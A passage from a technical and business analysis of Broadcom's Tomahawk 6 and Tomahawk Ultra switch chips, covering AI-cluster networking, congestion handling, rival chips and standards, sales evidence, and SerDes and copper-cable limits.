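That memory is small for so much traffic. The product brief for the version with co-packaged optics, Broadcom's *102.4-Tb/s Multilayer CPO Switch with 200G SerDes*, lists 267 megabytes, shared by all the ports. If data came in on every port at full speed and none could leave, the buffer would fill in 21 microseconds. Tomahawk 5 has 165 megabytes for half the bandwidth, which would fill in 26 microseconds. The chip can absorb short bursts, but the rest of the network has to keep longer queues from forming.

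### Two versions with the same core

Tomahawk 5 is a single piece of silicon. Tomahawk 6 has a central die that processes and queues packets, surrounded by smaller chiplets that hold the SerDes. Broadcom sells it in two versions, and Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that they differ only in the chiplets. ServeTheHome gives the part numbers:

| | 200-gigabit version | 100-gigabit version |
|---|---|---|
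| Part number | BCM78914 | BCM78910 |
| Number of lanes | 512 | 1,024 |
| Lanes in an 800-gigabit port | 4 | 8 |
| Ports at 800 gigabits | 128 | 128 |

An operator can also divide the bandwidth into 64 ports of 1.6 terabits, 256 of 400 gigabits or 512 of 200 gigabits. Mouser's distributor listing, *Broadcom BCM78910 102.4Tb/s Tomahawk® 6 Ethernet Switches* (2025), shows at most 512 ports, so doubling the lanes does not seem to double the radix.

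Which version a buyer needs depends mainly on the equipment at the other end of the cable. The 100-gigabit version connects directly to accelerators and optical transceivers that have 100-gigabit lanes, and Broadcom promotes it for longer copper cables. The 200-gigabit version needs half as many lanes for the same bandwidth, if the other equipment also supports 200-gigabit lanes. Broadcom released both at once because, Del Vecchio said, demand was too strong to make buyers of either version wait.

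Fitting more than 1,000 SerDes in one package was one of the main engineering problems. No package on the market came near the necessary size, and the designers had to prevent warping and signal loss. Broadcom doesn't publish an exact power figure, but Del Vecchio said the chip uses "well below 1,000 watts", compared with less than 512 watts for Tomahawk 5. Both upper limits work out to about 1 watt per 100 gigabits, so they don't show how much more efficient the new chip is.

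The larger power saving comes from the network around the chip. According to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, Del Vecchio said optical parts use about 70% of a network's power. A two-tier network of the new chips needs fewer of these parts, so it uses about half as much power as a three-tier network of previous-generation chips.

### Why AI traffic is hard for ordinary Ethernet

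Most data centers carry many small, unrelated flows. A flow is a series of packets from one program to another, and a switch must not change the order of the packets within it. Ethernet switches traditionally keep them in order by calculating a number, called a hash, from fields in each packet's header. The hash determines which link the packet takes. All packets in a flow have the same values in these fields, so they follow the same path.

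Suppose a switch has eight upward links and receives 8,000 flows, each using a thousandth of a link's capacity. The hash spreads the flows more or less at random, so the load is almost even, with each link getting about 1,000 flows, typically within 30 or so.

An AI cluster might instead send eight flows, each large enough to fill a link. The chance that the hash puts every flow on a different link is only 0.24%. On average, 2.75 of the eight links would carry nothing, while some of the others would carry more than one flow. Two flows that share a link each run at half speed.

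Del Vecchio said data center networks used to run at no more than 60% to 70% of their capacity, which left room for an uneven load. AI clusters need to run close to 100%.

Timing adds to the problem because, in training, the accelerators finish a calculation at about the same time and all start sending at once. The cluster then has to wait for the slowest transfer, as Arista's white paper points out. If each link had a one in 10,000 chance of being slow during a step, a cluster with 100 links would lose time in 1% of its steps, while one with 100,000 links would lose time in nearly all of them.

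The accelerators also exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes into another machine's memory without using that machine's processor. This is fast, but RDMA over ordinary Ethernet handles lost packets badly, so operators try to build networks that lose none.

### How the chip spreads the load

With dynamic load balancing, which earlier Tomahawk chips already had, the switch sends each new flow over the link carrying the least traffic instead of choosing a link by hash. But it measures traffic only on its own links, so it may send a flow over a quiet link to a switch whose link to the destination is already congested.

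Global load balancing also takes account of congestion farther along the path. Mohan Kalkunte, who heads architecture in Broadcom's core switching group, presents it as one of four functions that Broadcom sells under the name Cognitive Routing. Kalkunte (2025), in *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters*, lists the other three as well:

- Reactive path rebalancing moves flows that are already running when congestion appears on their path.
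- Fast link failover steers traffic around a broken link. On Arista's Tomahawk 5 switches, this takes less than 500 nanoseconds.
- Drop congestion notification informs the receiving machine when a packet meets a full queue.

Tomahawk 5 already has all four. For Tomahawk 6, Broadcom announced a second version with more detailed monitoring and faster failure detection, but the launch release has no figure for how much time it saves in a training job.

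How useful these functions are depends on where traffic is scheduled. Tomahawk chips are for networks where machines at the edge do most of the scheduling, while Broadcom's Jericho and Ramon chips schedule traffic inside the network, which allows simpler network cards. Del Vecchio said there is demand for both approaches.

In the multi-plane networks of OpenAI and Microsoft, the network cards already choose the paths data takes. Buyers with such cards need less advanced routing in the switch and mainly want bandwidth and ports. That could make it easier for a rival chip with the same bandwidth to replace Broadcom's.

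### When too much data goes to one place

Better load balancing doesn't help when many machines send data to the same machine at once, which is called incast. If 64 accelerators each sent 800 gigabits per second to a single 800-gigabit port, the queue would fill the entire 267-megabyte buffer in 42 microseconds. In practice one queue can't take all the memory. On Arista's switches, the limit for each queue shrinks as the shared buffer fills, so that one congested port leaves memory for the others.

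Ethernet networks that carry RDMA usually have two ways to slow senders down. One is priority flow control, in which a switch that is running out of memory signals its neighbor to stop sending briefly. A reserved part of the switch's buffer holds the packets already on the cable. This prevents losses, but the neighbor has to stop all traffic of the same priority, including packets bound for uncongested machines.

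Explicit congestion notification is more selective. The switch marks packets as its queue grows, and the receiver then notifies the sender, which slows only that flow. The weakness is the delay, since the warning has to reach the receiver before it can go back to the sender.

Tomahawk 6 has several functions that shorten this process. Kalkunte's presentation lists fast congestion notifications and a way of returning signals to the sender. With packet trimming, the chip can remove a packet's contents when a queue is full and forward the short remainder to the destination. The receiver can then identify the missing data immediately. Without trimming, the loss may go undetected until a timer runs out at the receiver or sender.

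### Ultra Ethernet and the retreat of InfiniBand

For a long time, companies usually avoided these problems by buying InfiniBand instead of Ethernet. InfiniBand had better support for RDMA but came almost entirely from Nvidia. By June 2025, The Next Platform saw a "uniform desire" among the big AI companies to leave InfiniBand and bring its features to Ethernet, where they could choose among suppliers.

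The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, writes the common standard for this. Del Vecchio sits on its steering committee. The first version of the specification covers scale-out networks, and the consortium aims to connect a million accelerators.

Allowing packets to arrive out of order is probably the most important change for load balancing. The receiving network card puts the data in the right place, so the sender no longer has to keep a flow on one path. In the example with eight large flows, each link could carry an eighth of every flow, and all eight links would be fully used. Arista also expects the standard to handle incast better and to provide congestion control that operators don't have to configure by hand.

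Two other functions were being added to the standard when Del Vecchio spoke in 2025. Link-level retry resends a damaged packet over only the link where the damage happened, instead of from the source. Credit-based flow control lets a device send only as much data as the next device has room for. Both are especially useful inside the rack, where even a short delay matters.

Ethernet has since proved effective in the largest clusters, including those of OpenAI and Meta. But in July 2026, Morgan wrote that InfiniBand might still be the preferred scale-out network in many supercomputing labs and "more than a few AI centers". He expected Ethernet sales to grow much faster than in the past as AI work shifts from training models to running them.

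The move to Ethernet also helps Broadcom's rivals, because customers who buy standard equipment can change suppliers more easily. Nvidia has its own Ethernet switches. Tomahawk 6 complies with the Ultra Ethernet standard, and Marvell, another designer of networking chips, designed its next switch chip to comply too, according to Marvell's *Teralynx® T100 Data Center Switch*.

### Who uses Tomahawk 6

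According to Statementdog's transcript of Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Kawwas said that "pretty much all" of the AI hyperscalers building XPUs with Broadcom had deployed Tomahawk 6, as had other companies. He also said that both versions were very successful.

This is good evidence that the chip is in use at several large companies, but Kawwas gave no sales figures, and "deployed" could mean anything from one cluster to all new ones. Harlan Sur, the JPMorgan analyst who had asked the question, said he had heard that Tomahawk 6 sales were growing faster at this stage than those of any earlier Broadcom switch chip, and that the chip was almost sold out. Kawwas agreed that it had been a "phenomenal success" but did not say whether it was almost sold out.

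Broadcom sells the chip to other companies, which build it into a switch with a power supply, cooling, ports and software. Micas Networks presented three such switches in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Micas Networks представила коммутаторы класса 102,4 Тбит/с на базе Broadcom Tomahawk 6* (2026). One uses the 100-gigabit version of the chip and has 128 ports of 800 gigabits each. It is air-cooled and four rack units (about 18 centimeters) tall. Another has 64 ports of 1.6 terabits each and is half as tall because it is liquid-cooled. Micas planned to begin production of both by the end of 2026. A third model, with co-packaged optics, was due in early 2027. All three run SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, so buyers don't depend on one company's software.

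DriveNets, which sells networking software and equipment, also announced a liquid-cooled and an air-cooled model for release in the third quarter of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems*. Arista introduced its Tomahawk 6 switches, the 7060XE7 series, in June. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Arista pairs them with larger switches from its 7800 series to reduce the number of tiers in scale-out networks.

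These dates are later than those Del Vecchio gave at the launch, when he expected equipment makers to have products ready in the first quarter of 2026 and customers to install them in the second. The hyperscalers that Kawwas mentioned were using the chip before the date Micas planned to start production. They presumably got their switches from other manufacturers or had them built to their own designs.

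### Was it the only 100-terabit switch?

In a press release for the OFC optical communications conference in March 2026, Broadcom called Tomahawk 6 the "first and only shipping" switch chip of its class. The known dates for rival chips support that claim at the time.

Cisco announced its 102.4-terabit chip, the Silicon One G300, on February 10, 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). That was eight months after Broadcom began shipping samples and one month before Broadcom announced volume production. Cisco claims that its chip improves job completion time by 28%. It attributes the gain to a fully shared packet buffer, load balancing based on the state of each path and faster reactions to broken links. Broadcom advertises much the same functions.

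Marvell was further behind. Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, reported on July 17 that the T100 would start sampling "any day now". Broadcom had shipped its samples 13 months earlier. If Marvell also needs nine months to go from samples to volume production, the T100 will ship in volume around April 2027.

The T100 could still be a serious competitor. Like the 200-gigabit version of Tomahawk 6, it uses 512 lanes, but Marvell put everything on a single die instead of using chiplets. Rishi Chugh, who runs Marvell's switching division, says this cuts power use by 25%. A large die is more likely to have a defect, but the T100 seems to have spare lanes. Morgan counted the SerDes blocks in a photograph of the chip and estimated that it has 608 lanes, so almost a hundred could fail and still leave 512 working. Marvell also has established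 customers. By 2025 it had sold more than 20 million 400-gigabit ports, which Morgan estimates is equivalent to about 1.25 million switches.

Nvidia is harder to compare with Broadcom because it sells complete switches, not chips, so its product is not a direct substitute for a company that wants to buy a chip and design its own switch. Bob Wheeler, an analyst at market research firm LightCounting, told Gazettabyte in 2025 that Nvidia was the only other company to have announced a 102.4-terabit switch, with production scheduled for 2026. Broadcom could therefore have stopped being the only supplier within months of its March claim.

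The Next Platform expected Cisco and Nvidia to follow Broadcom first, then Marvell, the smaller designer Xsight Labs and finally Huawei. US export controls limit Huawei to Chinese factories, which were then still using an older 7-nanometer process. In 2025, Broadcom claimed a lead of six months to a year. Its lead over Marvell in samples turned out to be slightly longer than that.

### Was Broadcom gaining share?

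Tan's other claim in March, that Broadcom was gaining share in networking, is harder to check because IDC's market figures measure sales of complete switches. When Arista sells a switch with a Tomahawk chip inside, IDC counts the full price as Arista's revenue. Broadcom's AI networking revenue, on the other hand, also covers parts that are not switches. A comparison of growth rates can still give a rough idea:

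| Sales | Period | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data center Ethernet switches, all makers | January to March 2026 | 61% |
| Broadcom AI networking | November 2025 to January 2026 | 60% |
| Broadcom AI networking | February to April 2026 | about 140% |
| Broadcom AI networking | May to July 2026 | about 150% |

In the quarter that Tan was reporting on, Broadcom's networking revenue grew at about the same rate as the switch market. The growth rate offers no sign of a gain in share. The next quarter overlaps with two of the three months in IDC's figure, and by then Broadcom was growing more than twice as fast. (The 140% is an estimate, based on a networking share of almost 40% and AI revenue of about $10.8 billion.)

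Broadcom has therefore probably gained share in AI networking as a whole since March. A gain in switch chips is less certain, because optical parts may have produced much of the growth. IDC's figure also includes non-AI switches, whose sales are likely to grow more slowly, so Broadcom could outgrow that market just by keeping its share of AI switches.

Nvidia limits how far Broadcom's share can rise. ServeTheHome warned in 2025 that Nvidia was effectively closing its accelerator systems to other companies' network cards and PCI Express switches. Broadcom can still sell Ethernet switches to the owners of those systems, but it loses sales of the parts closest to the GPU.

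### Tomahawk 7

Tan said on the September call that Broadcom had "just taped out" the chip's successor, Tomahawk 7, which he described as the industry's first Ethernet switch chip with 200 terabits per second. At tape-out, the design goes to the factory. Broadcom then has to test the first chips and correct any faults before selling them in volume.

Tan gave no shipping date for Tomahawk 7. In June 2025, The Next Platform expected the chip in about two years, and its successor, the 409.6-terabit Tomahawk 8, perhaps two years after that. If samples of Tomahawk 7 go out in mid-2027 and the move to volume production takes as long as it did for Tomahawk 6, volume shipments will begin around March 2028, in Broadcom's fiscal 2028. The growth in switch sales the company expects in fiscal 2027 would then have to come almost entirely from chips it already sells.

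Buyers have a strong reason to want the new chip early. When a switch maker needs twice as many ports at the same speed, one chip with twice the bandwidth can replace six older ones. Four of the older chips would connect to the outside and two would link those four together, which adds delay and cost.

It is not yet clear how Broadcom will divide the bandwidth. On the call, Sur referred to 200-gigabit SerDes, which would mean 1,024 lanes, twice as many as in the 200-gigabit version of Tomahawk 6. If each lane could serve as a separate port, a two-tier network could connect 524,288 accelerators on each plane, four times as many as with Tomahawk 6. With 400-gigabit lanes, the chip would need 512 lanes. The maximum would stay at 131,072 accelerators on each plane, but each accelerator would get twice the bandwidth.

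## Tomahawk Ultra: Ethernet between the accelerators of one rack

On July 15, 2025, six weeks after launching Tomahawk 6, Broadcom (2025) announced the Tomahawk Ultra switch chip for the scale-up network inside the rack. Its bandwidth is 51.2 terabits per second, half that of Tomahawk 6, but its latency is only 250 nanoseconds. Arista measured about 650 nanoseconds for a switch with Tomahawk 5, which has the same bandwidth as Ultra. Broadcom wants customers to use Tomahawk Ultra in place of special-purpose links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

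### Reading a neighbor's memory

In the scale-up network, accelerators read and write each other's memory directly. A single read or write may cover only 64 or 256 bytes, and a program makes huge numbers of them.

Each read crosses the network twice, as a request and then as a reply. Broadcom says one trip between two XPUs through Tomahawk Ultra takes less than 400 nanoseconds, so a read takes less than 800 nanoseconds plus the time to fetch the data. An accelerator can keep busy during the wait by starting many reads at once, but its circuits must then track all of them.

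A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack can receive 7.2 terabits, or 900 gigabytes, per second over its scale-up links. To sustain that rate with a round-trip delay of 800 nanoseconds, an accelerator needs 720 kilobytes in transit at all times, or about 2,800 reads of 256 bytes each. If the switch took 650 nanoseconds instead of 250, each one-way trip would take 800 nanoseconds instead of 400, and the accelerator would have to track twice as many reads.

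Sometimes the accelerators have no other work to do while they wait for data. In DeepSeek's calculation for its own model, they exchange data twice in every layer, and at the speed of the GB200 rack the two exchanges would take 6.7 microseconds. Two trips of 400 nanoseconds each would add 12% to that time, and two of 800 nanoseconds each would add 24%.

Lost packets are also a bigger problem than in the scale-out network, where communication software can request missing data again. A processor's read from memory has to return a value, because ordinary programs have no instructions for what to do if it doesn't, so the scale-up hardware has to make sure every packet arrives.

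### Small packets at full speed

Ethernet had a poor reputation for this kind of work. Del Vecchio blames the design of traditional data center switches, according to dgttech's *Broadcom Aims to Reimagine the Ethernet Switch for HPC and AI*. Their designers aimed for high throughput with large packets and for networks that could span the globe, but neither goal helps much inside a rack.

When packets are smaller, a switch has to process more headers for the same bandwidth. Tomahawk Ultra can forward 77 billion packets per second, enough to handle 64-byte packets, the smallest Ethernet allows, arriving back to back on every port. Tomahawk 5 has 32 input pipelines that each process roughly a billion packets per second, so it could keep up with its full bandwidth only if packets averaged about 180 bytes or more.

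Broadcom also shortened the headers. An ordinary packet carries addresses that would work across a whole data center or the internet, and its headers take up 46 bytes. In a rack, nine bits are enough to tell 512 devices apart. Tomahawk Ultra can work with headers of as little as 10 bytes, and Broadcom says the packets still comply fully with the Ethernet standard. The saving depends on how much data each packet holds. The table gives the share of a link's capacity that is left for data, assuming that the gap between packets takes the usual 20 bytes:

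| Data in each packet | With 46-byte headers | With 10-byte headers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 49% | 68% |
| 256 bytes | 80% | 90% |
| 4,096 bytes | 98% | 99% |

The change makes almost no difference for large transfers, but the same cable carries 13% more data when each packet holds 256 bytes, and 38% more when each holds 64 bytes.

Ultra's low latency may require extra power. In a statement published with the launch, the manufacturer Inventec put power use at 800 watts at full bandwidth. If that figure is for the chip alone, not a complete switch, Ultra uses at least 56% more power than Tomahawk 5, which needs less than 512 watts. The two chips have the same pin layout, so switch makers can put Ultra on circuit boards they have already designed. Micas Networks and UfiSpace said this would help them bring out products sooner.

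### One damaged packet, with and without link-level retry

Suppose accelerator A is sending data to accelerator B through a switch at 800 gigabits per second, and electrical noise damages a packet on the cable between the switch and B. The sender adds redundant bits to the signal so that the receiver can repair small errors, a technique called forward error correction. This packet has too many errors to repair, so B's port discards it.

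Without link-level retry, only A can replace the packet:

1. B notices the gap when the next packet arrives and asks A to resend. The request takes 400 nanoseconds to reach A.
2. A sends the packet again, which takes another 400 nanoseconds.
3. During those 800 nanoseconds, A has sent 80 kilobytes of later data. Simple RDMA hardware discards everything that arrives after a gap, in which case A has to send all of that again too.

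The delay can be much longer if the damaged packet was the last one in the transfer, because no later packet reveals the gap and A resends only when a timer runs out. With a 1-millisecond timer, an exchange that should have taken 6.7 microseconds takes about 150 times as long.

With link-level retry, the switch keeps a copy of each packet until the port at the other end of the cable confirms that it has arrived intact. If the packet is damaged, B's port reports the error to the switch, which sends its copy without involving A. If the report and the new copy each take 100 nanoseconds, B has the packet 200 nanoseconds after finding the error. The copies take up only 20 kilobytes of the switch's memory for each 800-gigabit port, or 1.3 megabytes for all 64 ports.

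How much time link-level retry saves depends on how often packets fail. At full speed, a rack of 72 GPUs with 256 bytes of data in each packet would send about 230 billion packets per second. If one in a trillion failed, the rack would lose a packet every four or five seconds, and even a one-millisecond stall each time would hardly matter. If one in a billion failed, it would lose about 230 per second, and stalls of that length could take up almost a quarter of the time. Link-level retry therefore helps training speed mainly when a cable or connector is in poor condition. It matters for direct memory reads even when losses are rare, because a single failed read can stop a program.

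### Credits instead of stop signals

A switch can also drop an undamaged packet because it has no memory left to hold it. Priority flow control pauses the sender only when the receiver's memory is already running out, while the credit-based flow control in Tomahawk Ultra limits the sender in advance. The receiving port reports its free memory to the sender as credit. The sender subtracts the size of each packet from this credit and stops when it reaches zero. The receiver returns credit as it forwards packets and frees memory.

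The memory can't overflow, because every packet has a place reserved before it leaves. To keep the link busy, the credit has to cover the data sent while earlier credit is on its way back. For an 800-gigabit link with a round trip of 200 nanoseconds, that is again 20 kilobytes.

Credits prevent packet loss but not congestion. If 63 accelerators write to the same accelerator at once, its port can take only one sixty-third of what they could send. The switch's queue fills up, the switch stops returning credits, and the senders wait. Unless the switch keeps a separate queue for each destination, packets for idle accelerators get stuck behind packets for the busy one. In a single-tier network, this congestion stays inside the rack.

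### Adding numbers inside the switch

Tomahawk Ultra can also do some of the arithmetic that accelerators otherwise do for each other, such as the all-reduce that tensor parallelism often needs. When eight GPUs combine 50 megabytes in a ring, each sends 87.5 megabytes in 14 steps. This takes 97 microseconds at 900 gigabytes per second, and a 400-nanosecond delay at each step brings the total to about 103 microseconds.

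If the switch does the addition, each GPU sends its 50 megabytes only once. The switch adds the eight lists as they arrive and sends the total back to all eight GPUs. If it can add as fast as the data comes in, the operation takes about 56 microseconds.

In larger groups, the amount of data each accelerator sends falls by almost half, and the delay falls by much more. A ring of 64 accelerators takes 126 steps, which add 50 microseconds of delay even when the accelerators have very little data to combine. This delay matters most when a model is answering users, because the accelerators then combine small amounts of data very often.

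Broadcom says the function works with any make of accelerator and can shorten jobs, but its launch announcement gives no figure for the time saved. Nvidia's NVLink switches can add up data too.

### Scale-Up Ethernet and ESUN

Besides a switch, a scale-up network needs circuits in each accelerator that turn memory reads and writes into packets and back again. Broadcom's design for this is Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), a public specification. The figure of less than 400 nanoseconds between XPUs applies to accelerators that use SUE. Broadcom also offers a reduced version, SUE-Lite, which takes up less space on the accelerator and uses less power, leaving more of both for computing.

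A supplier that publishes its own specification still controls it. The industry's shared effort is ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking). It began in October 2025 within the Open Compute Project, a group in which data center operators and their suppliers develop hardware designs together.

A year later, suppliers were announcing products for ESUN. In October 2026, Arista presented designs for complete racks with "scale-up based on ESUN Ethernet" (Cooney, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, 2026). The designs combine Arista's switches with fiber panels, liquid cooling, power supplies and rack controllers. AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm are partners in the effort. The same month, Marvell announced a retimer that supports ESUN as well as ordinary Ethernet and UALink (ServerNews, *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового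 поколения для ИИ-кластеров*, 2026).

ESUN had moved beyond discussions between companies by late 2026. But a supplier can advertise support for a standard well before accelerators and switches from different makers work together without extra effort. Arista's partnerships suggest that customers still need help combining them.

The ESUN standard doesn't favor Tomahawk Ultra in particular. Arista's rack designs use switches from a series that Arista introduced in June with Tomahawk 6 chips. If ESUN succeeds, Broadcom may sell more of both chips, but any other maker of Ethernet switch chips may also sell more of its own.

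### NVLink, the established choice

Nvidia has sold NVLink since 2016 and refined it over several generations of GPUs. It designs the GPUs, the links, the switches and much of the software that moves data between them, so it can test everything together before shipping it. This helps buyers of Nvidia racks, who get a working scale-up network without having to make parts from several companies work together.

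The disadvantage is that the buyer depends on one supplier for all of it. Companies that design their own accelerators have a further problem, because NVLink belongs to Nvidia. In 2025 Nvidia began offering it to makers of custom chips as NVLink Fusion, but they would still rely on a competitor for a central part of their system.

Nvidia's racks come with NVLink as their scale-up network, so most owners of Nvidia GPUs are not in the market for Broadcom's scale-up switches, however good Tomahawk Ultra is. Broadcom's potential customers are the companies that build XPUs and the owners of other makers' GPUs, mainly AMD's. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data center business, endorsed Tomahawk Ultra at its launch and spoke of combining it with AMD's Instinct GPUs.

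### UALink, the open rival that lost its switch

UALink was an attempt to create an open equivalent of NVLink that any company could build into its chips. *AI基础设施撞上“墙* (张, 2026) reports that Dave Lazovsky, an executive vice president in charge of data center networking at Marvell, a UALink supporter, described three approaches to scale-up at an industry event in 2026. Some companies preferred Ethernet, others UALink, and one was building a network entirely of its own design. Lazovsky said that UALink, like NVLink, works directly with memory reads and writes, and that this makes it inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets.

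The argument has some merit. Even with Broadcom's shortest headers, packets with 256 bytes of data leave a tenth of an Ethernet link's capacity unused. With ordinary headers the loss would be a fifth, so Broadcom has removed about half of the disadvantage. A buyer might accept the rest in return for a technology that more companies make and more engineers know.

In early December 2026, Marvell dropped its plans for native UALink switches, according to Shilov (2026) in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*. On the company's earnings call, the chief executive quoted a networking-industry saying, "Ethernet always wins". Marvell will instead work on Ethernet products for scale-up, including UALink-over-Ethernet, which carries UALink's memory operations over an Ethernet network.

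The small number of large buyers may help to explain the decision. Lazovsky estimated that about four companies account for more than 75% of the potential market for data center infrastructure, so a new kind of switch needs an order from at least one of them to pay for its development.

Shilov expects other technology to supplant UALink, but some of UALink will probably survive in another form. Accelerator designers who have already built its memory operations into their chips could keep those operations and run them over Ethernet. Marvell's October retimer can also carry UALink signals. Other companies can still make native UALink switches, but the loss of a supplier as large as Marvell makes it riskier for accelerator designers to count on such switches.

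UALink-over-Ethernet is good for Broadcom in that it turns customers of a rival standard into possible buyers of Ethernet switches. But Marvell will now put its effort into the same market, and it already has a 102.4-terabit Ethernet chip on the way.

Smaller suppliers are also growing in scale-up. Astera Labs, which makes connectivity chips for AI data centers, expects its Scorpio switch chips to become its largest source of revenue by the end of 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*). Liu attributes the expected shift to rising demand for scale-up equipment.

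### Who was using it by September 2026

Broadcom said at the launch in July 2025 that Tomahawk Ultra was already shipping. According to Statementdog, Kawwas said on the September 2026 call that customers were deploying it in scale-up networks "starting actually this quarter", with more to come in fiscal 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) took this to mean the quarter that ended on August 2, though Kawwas could also have meant the one then under way. Either way, deployment began roughly a year after the launch.

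Accelerators are a more likely cause of the delay than switch makers. To get the lowest latency, customers need accelerators with SUE built in, and an accelerator takes years to design. Switch makers can't have caused much of the delay, since the chip fits their existing boards.

Many customers use Tomahawk 6 for the same job. Kawwas said that companies building XPUs with Broadcom used to put Tomahawk 5 in their scale-up networks and were now moving to Tomahawk 6, while some were choosing Ultra. CRN reported that Ultra's attraction is its low latency, while Tomahawk 6's is its bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of Tomahawk 6 takes twice as many Ultra chips. Ultra therefore best suits workloads in which accelerators exchange small amounts of data and wait for the answers, while Tomahawk 6 best suits those in which they move large blocks.

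Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked on the call how many of Broadcom's XPU customers also buy Tomahawk Ultra. Kawwas answered that both Ethernet chips were in use in XPU clusters and some GPU clusters, but he gave no number. He said Ultra's adoption had surprised Broadcom.

Given the timing, Ultra probably contributed little to the networking growth that Tan forecast in March 2026. Broadcom's sales of scale-up switches that year must have come mostly from Tomahawk 5 and Tomahawk 6. Ultra could matter more in fiscal 2027, but not for every XPU customer. Google's TPUs, which Anthropic also uses, have their own scale-up links and don't need an Ethernet switch for that purpose.

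Some of the demand may come from outside AI. Broadcom also designed the chip for supercomputers that run scientific simulations, in which processors exchange many small messages. The chip supports several network layouts common in those machines, including some in which each switch connects only to its neighbors.

### Does it perform as well as NVLink?

Tan went further than Kawwas on the September call, saying that Tomahawk Ultra made it possible to scale up within a rack on Ethernet "for the first time" and would perform "just as well as anything else that exists prior to that", especially on loss and latency.

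The first claim is too strong. Kawwas said later on the same call that customers had already used Tomahawk 5, also an Ethernet chip, for scale-up. Ultra may still be the first Ethernet switch designed mainly for this purpose.

Tan cited no test results for the second claim. The figures of 250 nanoseconds, 400 nanoseconds and 77 billion packets per second are Broadcom's own. Several equipment makers repeated the 250-nanosecond figure in statements for the launch, but they planned to sell switches with the chip and did not say they had measured that figure themselves.

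The features make the claim plausible, because link-level retry and credits are well-understood methods that together address the two main causes of packet loss. Latency is harder to judge, because the delay through an unloaded switch is only part of the delay that affects a program. A fair comparison with NVLink would run the same model on racks with the same number of accelerators and the same bandwidth per accelerator, and would measure how long memory reads take when the network is busy. Even then, the accelerators would differ as well as the switches, so the result would partly reflect how well each company's chips handle waiting for data.

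## SerDes and copper cable: the electrical links inside the rack

Every link in a scale-up network has a SerDes circuit at each end, whether it runs NVLink, UALink or Ethernet. Two of the four reasons Tan gave in March for the growth in networking were that large buyers were choosing Broadcom's 200-gigabit SerDes and that it let them keep using copper cable inside the rack. How long they can keep using copper depends on how much of a very fast signal survives a meter or two of cable.

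### How a SerDes works

Inside a chip, the data for a 200-gigabit lane might travel on 200 parallel wires, each carrying a billion bits per second. It crosses to the other machine over a single pair of conductors as follows:

1. The transmitter collects the bits from the parallel wires and adds check data for forward error correction. Ethernet's usual code adds 30 check values to every 514 data values of ten bits each.
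2. It takes the bits two at a time and sends each pair as one of four voltage levels. Engineers call this PAM4, for four-level pulse-amplitude modulation, and each voltage sent is a symbol.
3. The signal weakens and blurs on its way through the cable.
4. The receiver works out from the signal itself when each symbol begins, since no separate wire carries a clock, as Alphawave Semi explains. It then measures the voltage and removes most of the blurring, a step called equalization.
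5. It turns the levels back into bits and uses the check data to correct up to 15 wrong values in each block. The bits then continue on parallel wires.

A lane runs faster than its nominal rate because it also carries check data and encoding overhead. Synopsys' *An Insight into the World of the 224Gbps Electrical Interface* gives 106.25 gigabits per second as the true rate of a 100-gigabit lane. With the same overhead, a 200-gigabit lane runs at 212.5 gigabits per second, or 106.25 billion symbols per second at two bits per symbol. Suppliers often call these circuits 224-gigabit SerDes, which corresponds to 112 billion symbols per second, according to the connector and cable maker Molex.

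Each symbol lasts about 9.4 picoseconds, long enough for the signal to travel roughly 2 millimeters. A one-meter cable therefore holds about 500 symbols at any moment.

Before 56-gigabit SerDes, most links used two voltage levels, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Evolution Of Equalization Techniques In High-Speed SerDes For Extended Reaches*. PAM4 uses four levels, which carries twice as much data at the same symbol rate. But the gaps between levels are a third as large, so less noise can make the receiver mistake one level for another.

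Equalization matters more as symbols get shorter. A cable weakens the fast-changing parts of a signal most, so a sharp step in voltage arrives as a slow ramp that runs into the next symbols. If each symbol adds 30% of its voltage to the next one, the receiver can identify a symbol and then subtract 30% of its voltage from the next measurement. Real receivers correct for many neighboring symbols at once. Synopsys' *Achieving Seamless Interoperability with 224 Gbps SerDes* lists another method, in which the receiver looks for the most likely sequence of symbols instead of deciding on each one separately.

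### Why copper's reach shrinks as lanes get faster

At higher frequencies, current concentrates near the surface of a conductor and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. A meter of cable therefore loses more of a fast signal than of a slow one, and a receiver can compensate for only a limited amount of loss.

IEEE 802.3, the working group that writes the Ethernet standard, set a limit of 40 decibels on signal loss between chips for 200-gigabit lanes that cross a backplane, a board that connects other boards (IEEE 802.3's *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives* (2024)). At that limit, the signal arrives with a hundredth of its original voltage. Losses in the chip packages, circuit boards and connectors all count toward the limit.

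Suppose a link can tolerate 40 decibels of loss, and the boards and connectors account for 20 and a one-meter cable for the other 20. If doubling the frequency doubled both losses, the boards and connectors alone would reach the limit, leaving nothing for the cable, so designers are trying to bypass the circuit board. In co-packaged copper, the cables attach directly to the chip's package.

Published figures for copper's reach differ by more than a factor of two:

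| Speed of each lane | Minimum reach in IEEE objectives | Approximate limit according to Marvell |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 5 meters | not given |
| 50 gigabits per second | 3 meters | not given |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 meters | 5 meters |
| 200 gigabits per second | 1 meter | 2.5 meters |
| 400 gigabits per second | 1 meter | too short to connect a full rack |

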